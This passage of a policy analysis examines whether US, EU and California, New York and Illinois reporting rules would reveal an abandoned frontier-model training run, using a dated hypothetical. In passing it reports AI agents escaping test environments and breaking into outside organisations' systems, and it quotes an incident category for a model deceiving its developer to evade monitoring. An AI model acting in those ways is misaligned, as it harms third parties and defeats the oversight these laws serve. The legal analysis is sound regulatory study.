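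If the notice covers only future plans, the department learns almost nothing from the run's absence in July, because a successful run would have finished on 28 June and would be missing too. Officials could not tell whether the run had succeeded until the developer released a model, and perhaps not even then.

Under the broader interpretation, a run that finished at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would appear in July as an activity of the past quarter. The abandoned run would not appear, because it never used more than 10^26 operations and so was never an applicable activity. An official who compared the April and July filings could infer that the plan had changed. The developer might have stopped the run, cut it to below the threshold, or postponed it beyond the next six months.

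If the example's chips had run at 50% utilisation, the run would have passed the threshold before the developer abandoned it, and under the broader interpretation the developer would have had to include it in the July notice. The department would then have had a record of the run, but not of whether it finished.

The proposal contains a second inconsistency, about what the quarterly affirmations cover. In its explanation, Commerce described them as statements that a company has no "additions, updates, or changes" since its last report. A developer that had reported a run as under way and then abandoned it could hardly say that. But the text of the regulation, which lawyers would normally rely on, asked only for an affirmation of no applicable activities, and this developer could truthfully give one. If Commerce had moved the wording about changes into the regulation, the developer would have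 had to report that the run was over.

No provision required a developer to explain why a run had ended. The department was free to choose its questions and could have asked, but the procedure gave it few opportunities. Questions followed a notice of applicable activities, and a developer with none would send an affirmation instead. If the developer had listed another run in July, the department could have asked about both runs. Otherwise it could have sent a late clarification question about the April answers or used its wider powers under section 705. In each case, an official would first have had to notice that the run was missing and decide that it mattered.

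The Commerce Department's aims make it seem unlikely that officials would look closely at failed runs. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that would have run the scheme, announced the proposal, it emphasised that models should be safe and reliable, withstand cyberattacks and be of little use to foreign adversaries. An official with those priorities would focus on strong models, and would see a half-trained model that its developer had abandoned as reassuring or unimportant.

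A run that reached its planned end but missed its target would have been even harder to recognise. The department would have known about the run and could have demanded its red-team results, but those tests measure whether a model is dangerous. A low score could mean that the model is weak or that its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. The department did not propose to ask developers what they expected a model to achieve, so it would have had no target to compare the results with.

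The public would not have seen these filings. Commerce could perhaps have published totals, such as the number of runs planned and completed in a year. But with at most 15 companies reporting, competitors might have been able to work out which company had failed to complete a planned run.

### What became of the order, the rule and the answers

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that some amended version of the rule would probably take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. In mid-November AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still classed the rule as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the instruction the department had been carrying out, by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders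 and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The rule does not appear to have gone any further, which is consistent with CNA's report in September 2026 that the country had no broad disclosure requirement.

Developers therefore never had to send the quarterly notices. The January 2024 survey was the only round of compulsory reporting that Commerce described in its proposal.

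It is unclear what happened to the answers to the survey. The Defense Production Act keeps them confidential, so revoking the order did not entitle anyone to see them. The department may still hold them and could in principle use them to help reconstruct which large runs companies were planning at the start of 2024, but it has given no public sign of doing so.

Under the Act, a later president could tell Commerce to start collecting reports again without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The same critics would probably object.

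### Voluntary review before release

The Trump administration returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The immediate cause was Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report, this alarmed officials who had previously preferred to leave the industry alone.

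Under the White House's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, a developer can choose to submit a model to the government, which assesses its cyber abilities with classified tests. If officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives them access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme, and it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

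This process does not cover the start of a training run. A developer needs a model to submit, and has a reason to submit one only if it plans to release it. The developer in the example would have had half-trained weights and no plans for them. Even a completed model that missed its target would probably not be covered, because officials designate models by their cyber abilities and not by the compute used to train them. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

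Companies had already made similar arrangements with the government. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pre-release reviews in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The 2024 agreements gave officials access to major new models before and after public release but did not require anyone to publish the results.

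OpenAI responded to the June order by calling for a stronger, binding national framework with compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that the company's motives were partly commercial, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded developers. Compulsory review would cover companies that decline to take part, but it would still be triggered by release, so it would miss runs that are abandoned.

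### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on how developers should oversee their most capable models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

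Unlike the June order, the accord covers training. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, whether the models behave as intended) during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives reports from both and must see that the company fixes any problems.

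A company that followed the accord would have good records of a run like the one in the example. Its monitors would have measured the model's abilities during training, its internal team would know that training had stopped on day 50, and an outside auditor might learn of it too. But the reports go to the company's own board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the published accounts of it include no duty to tell the government that a run has begun or ended.

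The accord could matter more later, because the signatories agreed to develop common standards that governments might eventually write into law. A regulator with the power to see the auditors' reports could then look for failed runs in them. It would still need to know which runs to ask about, unless the standards required auditors to list every run.

In October the administration began to consider compulsory reporting again, this time of incidents. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says a central priority is how companies report incidents and how government and industry respond. He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's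 website during testing. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter under which the force would examine whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

A duty of this kind would reveal some failed runs. If a developer stopped training because the model had broken into another company's computers, it would have to report the break-in, and officials would probably hear about the run as well. The developer in the example stopped because the model was disappointing, which fits none of the reportable categories of incident. The government would thus miss runs that ended because a model was weak, and the failures it learned about would be skewed towards the most capable and dangerous models.

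Companies and the White House have since agreed on dates for the accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, says the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want the independent committee that will review compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. Clayton's recommendations are due at about the same time. His public comments so far have been about harm that AI systems cause and have not mentioned notices for training runs.

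## Notifying the European Commission of a run

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company developing one of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces these rules through its AI Office. This duty can begin before training does, and it is in force, unlike the American quarterly notices. The company files once for each model, so the Commission's knowledge of a failed run depends largely on a single document, usually written before anyone knows how the run will go.

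### The presumption and the deadline

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, in two cases. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation.

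Under Article 52, a provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The second half of that wording matters most for large runs. The developer in the example knew the size of its run when planning it, so its deadline comes before 21 March, which is two weeks after the run passed 10^25 on day 7.

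### When a developer knows

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer is expected to make an estimate before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer is treated as knowing this and has two weeks to notify the Commission. In the example, a developer that makes its estimate on the last possible day, 28 February, would have to notify by 14 March.

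The estimate covers the whole development of the model, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, which the developer can rarely plan in detail before seeing the pre-trained model. This uncertainty makes no difference for a run planned at eighteen times the threshold, but it could determine whether the developer must notify the Commission of a run planned at 8 × 10^24. In a later dispute about what the developer knew, its documented assumptions would be important evidence.

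A provider must manage a model's risks throughout the model's "lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run. Smaller experimental runs before that fall outside the lifecycle. The Commission includes all the provider's later work on the model, because developers merge the weights of several models, compress them, and train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to tell where one model stops and another begins.

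This definition affects how failures appear in the Commission's files. A developer that abandons a run and starts again with fresh weights has begun a new model and must file a new notice. Officials could then compare notices with releases and see that some models were never released. If the developer instead continues from the abandoned weights, it is still working on the same model and needs no second notice, so the files don't record the setback.

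### What a notice contains, and how to contest the label

A notice can be short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The guidelines do not list a start date, an expected end date, the location of the chips or the capability the developer hopes to reach. For the example run, the essential content would be "1.8 × 10^26 FLOP" and a few paragraphs of method.

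The provider can use the same filing to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, usually because the model will not be among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit the model's actual or expected benchmark scores. The Commission suggests forecasting expected scores with scaling analyses, which project a large model's results from those of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. Safeguards don't help the argument, because a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must manage.

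Contesting the label does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end the day the provider is notified. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The developer in the example would probably lose such a challenge, since the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold.

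The forecasts in a contested notice are the closest the European system comes to recording a target. They would help identify runs that fell short, but only providers contesting the label have to supply them, and those providers have a reason to forecast low scores. A provider that accepts the label can leave its expectations out, even if it expects to build the best model in the world. After a successful challenge, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, but this mainly catches models that turn out stronger than forecast.

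A developer whose model turns out weaker than expected has no obvious procedure for removing the systemic-risk label. Article 52 lets it argue against the label "with its notification", which for a large run usually means before training. A reassessment procedure opens six months after a decision, but it covers only models that the Commission itself designated. The developer could still write to the AI Office informally, and might do so if it wanted lighter duties for a model it intended to release.

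### Duties while the model is still in training

The other duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment a model meets the condition, which in the example is 7 March. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect the weights and the physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The Commission counts serious security breaches as incidents, including theft of the weights or the model itself copying them out. The provider would therefore have to report a breach that ended a run, but not a run that ended because the model was disappointing.

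Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods to the AI Office, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

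The Code's main document during training is a Safety and Security Framework, in which a company sets out how it assesses and manages systemic risk. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give the AI Office access to it within five business days. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must also show who in the company is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works.

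A framework describes the company's general procedures and may cover several models, so it reveals little about any one run. The Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model, but it is due only by the time the signatory places that model on the market. A developer that abandons the model before then never has to submit one.

Signatories also keep technical documentation on each model. Under the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office receives this documentation only on request and may request only what it strictly needs. The Act requires the documentation for models placed on the market, so a developer may never complete it for a model it abandons.

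The AI Office encourages informal contact with developers while they train models. An official might well learn of a cancelled run from a phone call before any formal procedure revealed it, but only if the developer chose to share it.

### Whether the duty covers a model that never reaches the market

Under the AI Act's definitions, it is unclear whether a developer must notify the Commission of a run it abandons. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a model in training is in development in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A developer that abandons its model never places it on the market, so it could argue that it never became a provider and that Article 52's duty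 to notify never applied to it.

The argument that the duty to notify applies during training starts with the deadline in Article 52. A duty to notify when a developer learns that a model "will" pass the threshold makes most sense before release, during planning or training. If Article 3(63) removed every unreleased model from the Act, that wording would apply to almost nothing, though it could still cover a model released below the threshold that its developer planned to train further. The recital about allocating compute in advance and the Commission's idea of a lifecycle also depend on the assumption that notice can come before training ends.

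The Commission's report on risk responsibility lists the usual methods of interpreting EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the rule. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should give a provision practical effect. The ordinary meaning of the definitions favours the market reading. The other methods favour the training reading, at least for a model whose developer intends to sell it in the EU, but they give much less support to a duty covering a model that nobody intended to sell there.

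The Commission's guidelines strongly suggest that the duty to notify depends on whether the developer intends to market the model. When the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks from companies that had trained, were training or planned to train a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market". This passage covers the transition to the new rules, but nothing suggests that the Commission would use a different test later. The Commission's *General FAQ* is less precise. It tells providers to notify "when developing" such a model, and elsewhere refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

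The table compares the two readings with the most likely result under the guidelines, for a model above 10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer does | Market reading | Training reading | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for the EU market and releases it | Notice due on release | Notice due once the developer knows | Notice due once the developer knows |
| Trains a model for the EU market and abandons it | No notice | Notice due once the developer knows | Notice due once the developer knows |
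| Trains a model purely for internal research | No notice | Notice arguably due | Probably no notice |
| Keeps a model in-house but relies on it to serve EU customers | Depends on what counts as the market | Notice due once the developer knows | Notice due, because this use counts as placing it on the market |
| Trains a model only for customers outside the EU | No notice | Doubtful | Probably no notice |

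The Commission's guidelines are unusually broad about models kept in-house. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company might therefore have to notify the Commission of a large model that it never sells but uses to produce training data for one it does sell. The guidelines do not discuss that example, and the Commission intends to assess such cases individually.

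A test based on intention is hard to enforce because the company holds the evidence. A developer might honestly be undecided about where it will release a model, or decide only after seeing the results. The Commission's guidelines also do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The definitions became a practical problem in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argued the research exemption put testing beyond the Act's reach. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who conceded that the rules would not apply during testing, but said they would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official was talking about incidents and may not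 have had notification in mind. But the same approach, if applied to Article 52, would make it difficult to fine a developer for not reporting a run it quietly stopped.

### The example run under Article 52

The table applies the Commission's guidelines to a hypothetical developer that intends to sell its model in the EU, has signed the Code, and completes its compute estimate on 1 February, a month before training starts.

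| Date | State of the run | What the developer must do | What the Commission holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Estimated at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Notify within two weeks | Nothing |
| 15 February | Not yet started | Submit the notice by this date | The compute estimate and the method |
| 7 March | Passes 10^25 FLOP | Begin the duties for models with systemic risk | The same |
| 15 March | Day 15 | Confirm its safety framework by this date | The framework, within five business days |
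| 19 April | Abandoned on day 50 | Nothing specific | A notice for a model that seems to be in training |
| 28 June | Would have finished | Nothing | The same notice |

Article 52 does not require a developer to withdraw its notice or report that a run has ended. The Commission would know that the developer had planned a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but the notice need not include an end date, so officials might not know when the run was due to finish. By the winter they could reasonably suspect a failure. They might also think that the developer was still refining the model, had kept it for internal use, or had decided not to release it in Europe.

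The renotification duty might create an exception. If the developer had persuaded the Commission that its planned model posed no systemic risk, abandoning the run could count as a substantial change in the facts behind that decision, and the developer might have to notify again. Under a literal interpretation, the Commission would then learn that this run had ended, even though it would not learn the same about a run whose model it considered a systemic risk.

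Abandoning the run doesn't bring the model back below the threshold either. The weights left on day 50 took 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than seven times the European threshold. The Commission says a model's lifecycle covers its development, availability and use, but gives no rule for when it ends if the developer cancels the run. A cautious developer that kept the weights would keep protecting them, and might tell the AI Office about the cancellation to clarify its position. A developer that deleted the weights would have little left to assess.

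The timing would change little if the developer waited until the day before training to make its estimate. The notice would be due on 14 March, two weeks into the run, and the Code would allow until 11 April to confirm the framework. Even this slow but lawful filing would arrive more than a month before the developer gave up. The Commission would therefore learn of the run but not of its failure, unless it asked or the developer volunteered the information.

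If a run reached 28 June but missed its target, and the developer released the model anyway, the AI Office would receive a Model Report with evaluation results. It would have no forecast to compare them with unless the developer had contested the label. If the developer kept the model to itself, the Commission would have the same notice as for the abandoned run.

### What the public would see

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A list based on notices could reveal a run to outsiders long before the model's release, or even if the model is never released. It would be the first official public record of that kind, but there are two obstacles.

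Under the market reading, an unreleased model would stay off the list, because the Act would not treat it as a general-purpose model. Under the training reading, the Commission could list the example model from 7 March, when it passed the threshold. But the Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes the list, and a developer could fairly claim that the existence of an unannounced run was a secret. The Commission would probably wait for the company to announce the run.

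Article 52 also does not require an entry to do more than identify the model, so an entry can omit how much compute the model used, when training began and whether it ended. If the Commission listed the example model and later deleted the entry, readers might guess that the developer had abandoned the model, but the Commission could also have deleted the entry after accepting that the model posed no systemic risk.

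The notices are unlikely to become public. The Commission has promised to keep information from its supervision of providers confidential under Article 78, which protects intellectual property, business information and public security. The only detailed document the Act requires every provider to publish is a summary of the training data for models placed on the market. The public would learn nothing about the example run from these sources unless the Commission listed it.

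### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duty to notify during the duty's first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, more than a large training run is likely to cost. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though the dispute over testing makes the extent of that power uncertain.

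If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine the provider and designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own authority, but only once it becomes aware of the model. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that deserve designation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, but they are unlikely to notice an abandoned run.

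Runs abandoned during the duty's first year may have gone unreported without penalty. The Commission said that from August 2026 it would fine providers that were not fully compliant on that date. A developer that failed to report a run in the autumn of 2025 and abandoned it that winter could argue that it had no model left to notify by August 2026. The duty also didn't cover runs that developers had abandoned before August 2025, since they no longer intended to sell the models.

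The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August 2026. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation. Some concerned copyright and went to companies without training-data summaries. Others went to developers of the most advanced models and, according to Mondaq, covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The reported topics did not include missing notifications or abandoned runs.

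OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a report by the broadcaster Euronews that Constantin summarises. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. The companies later volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had so far found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

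Companies and officials also disagree about which incidents require a formal report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems. The article notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. If a company can doubt its duty to report a security incident that the AI Office already knows about, it can more easily doubt its duty to report a disappointing run that nobody outside the company has noticed.

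There is little public evidence of how the notification duty works in practice. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk or said how many notices it has received. Several developers must have filed if they followed the guidelines, since training a leading model now takes far more than 10^25 FLOP. But outsiders cannot count the notices or compare them with released models to find runs that never led to a release.

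The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the consolidated law, shows no changes to the notification deadline, the process for contesting the label or the public list. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the omnibus postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, and banned systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Those bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

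## Filing under the California, New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws that apply to a company once it starts training a very large model. None of them requires the company to give notice of the run. The company must publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys that model, so an abandoned run never leads to one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the California and New York laws as minor but meaningful. Older summaries of the New York law may be out of date, because the final version, which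 the governor signed on 27 March 2026, differs a good deal from the bill that passed in 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

### When a company becomes a frontier developer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" for which the person "has used, or intends to use," more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

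Summaries often leave out the words about intention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for instance, describes frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models. Because of the omitted words, the company in the example, which planned to use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, becomes a frontier developer when training begins on 1 March, although it has used almost no compute. Planning a run without starting to train is not enough.

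Under the same wording, the company arguably stops being a frontier developer when it abandons the run on 19 April, if it has no other model above the threshold. By then it has used 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP and no longer intends to use more.

The definition of a frontier model also creates doubt, because it covers a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the half-trained model has not used that many. Read literally, the definition would leave the words about intention with no effect. The better interpretation is probably that a model in training counts as long as its developer intends to finish it. No court has had to decide this question.

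New York copied California's definition, but Illinois left out the part about intention. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". If the example run were the company's first attempt at this scale, it could argue that it was never a frontier developer under Illinois law.

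In all three states, most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd test for this purpose because a start-up can raise and spend large sums before it sells much. A fifty-day training run on 50,000 chips would cost $90 million to $180 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. A start-up could lose that much on a failed run and still be exempt from most of the duties.

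According to the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If engineers in California trained the example model on chips in Texas and then abandoned it, the act would not apply to it.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
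| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment | By the time of deployment |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
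| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | From 1 January 2027, then at least every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main recipient of filings | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
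| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents. The requirements for the framework, summaries, registration and audits apply only to large frontier developers. Lawyers disagree about when Illinois will start requiring transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the start date as 2028, but the Act sets that date only for the framework and the audits, so a cautious developer would be ready to publish transparency reports in January 2027.

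In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in the table, and only large frontier developers are subject to them. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face these penalties. The $1 million maximum is about 1% of what the example run cost.

### The safety framework and registration

A safety framework is a public document explaining how a large developer manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews safety before using a model extensively internally. The developer must review the framework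 every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

Like its European counterpart, a framework need not mention any particular run, but its publication could still reveal a company's first run above the threshold. A company with plenty of revenue from other products has to publish a framework in California once it starts such a run, and outsiders might notice. Publication is only weak evidence of a run, though, because companies also publish frameworks voluntarily. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers were already doing so.

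Registration is a slightly stronger signal. A large developer in New York or Illinois must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the Illinois agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed. If a company that had never released a large model appeared on that list, readers could reasonably guess that it had begun to train one. If no model followed, they might suspect the run had failed, though the company could also have kept the model for itself.

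The register reveals nothing of this kind about OpenAI or Anthropic, because they have to file for models they already operate. Neither state's law requires the statement to list models, compute or training dates. A New York filer must renew when it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The office would therefore at least receive a new filing if a developer sold the weights of a disappointing model above the threshold. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day in Illinois, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the same figure for New York.

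### The transparency report

All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access mainly for research. A developer can therefore have outside testers try a finished model, learn from them that it is weak, and drop it without publishing anything.

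If the developer releases the weak model anyway, it must publish a report by the day of release. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The laws do not require the report to state the compute, the length of training, the number of earlier attempts or the capability the developer had hoped for, so a reader could not tell that the model had missed its target.

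The laws probably also miss a large model used only to train a smaller one. The developer never deploys the large model, and releasing the smaller one requires no report if it is below the threshold. New York's original bill would have partly closed this gap. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, it treated a smaller model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million transferring capabilities to it from an existing frontier model. The final version does not contain that provision.

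### Summaries of risk from internal use

The quarterly summary is the only regular filing that can cover an unreleased model. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. If employees used a large model for several months before the company dropped it, the summary might describe that model.

The duty still leaves out most failed runs. It applies only if someone has used the model, and none of the laws defines internal use. A model that engineers are still training and have only tested is probably not in use in the ordinary sense. The wording also covers "any assessment", so a developer that never assessed a particular model would have nothing to summarise about it, even if its own framework required an assessment. A summary of the risks from all of a company's models also need not identify each model.

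When a company stops using a model, its next summary can leave the model out. An official comparing two summaries could notice the change and ask about it, but the company would also leave out a good model that it had replaced with a better one.

The public would not see the summaries. California restricts access to staff with a specific need to know, and all three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, since it refers to reports made under section 1421 when the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. But another provision requires the office to receive them confidentially, so a journalist who relied on the error would probably lose.

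### Incident reports

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

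The fourth kind can happen during training, even if no one is harmed. If the developer in the example had stopped on day 50 because the model was deceiving its monitoring system, it might have had to report the deception within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

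The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. In all three states, the reporting form must also ask whether internal use was involved. The developer does not have to state whether it continued training. A reportable incident also need not be a failure in the sense that matters to forecasters, since a model that can deceive its developer may be very capable. A developer that stops a run because the model is weak has no incident to report. The laws also exclude the financial consequences, because a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property.

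California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Such a report could cover a run like the example if something alarming happened before the developer abandoned it.

The public will learn about incidents from annual state reports, in which officials combine the incidents and remove the names. California's begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A reader might learn that companies had reported four incidents in a year, but not which models were involved.

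### Audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions.

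An outside auditor has a real chance of coming across a failed run, because checking whether engineers followed the safety framework may require the records of models in training, including abandoned ones. But the audit concerns compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries. If the company followed its procedures during a run and then abandoned it because the model was poor, the auditor has no reason to mention it. If the company skipped a test that its framework required, the auditor must describe the deviation where it is material, and the run might then appear in the report.

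The company must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Before publication it can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. An unannounced run would be an obvious thing to redact. The same redaction rules apply to the frameworks and transparency reports in all three states. A developer has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for at least five years. The state also receives the redacted audit report. Officials can request access to the auditor's report, but the Act lets the company keep the permitted redactions.

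According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. New York's original bill also required an annual audit, but the final version does not.

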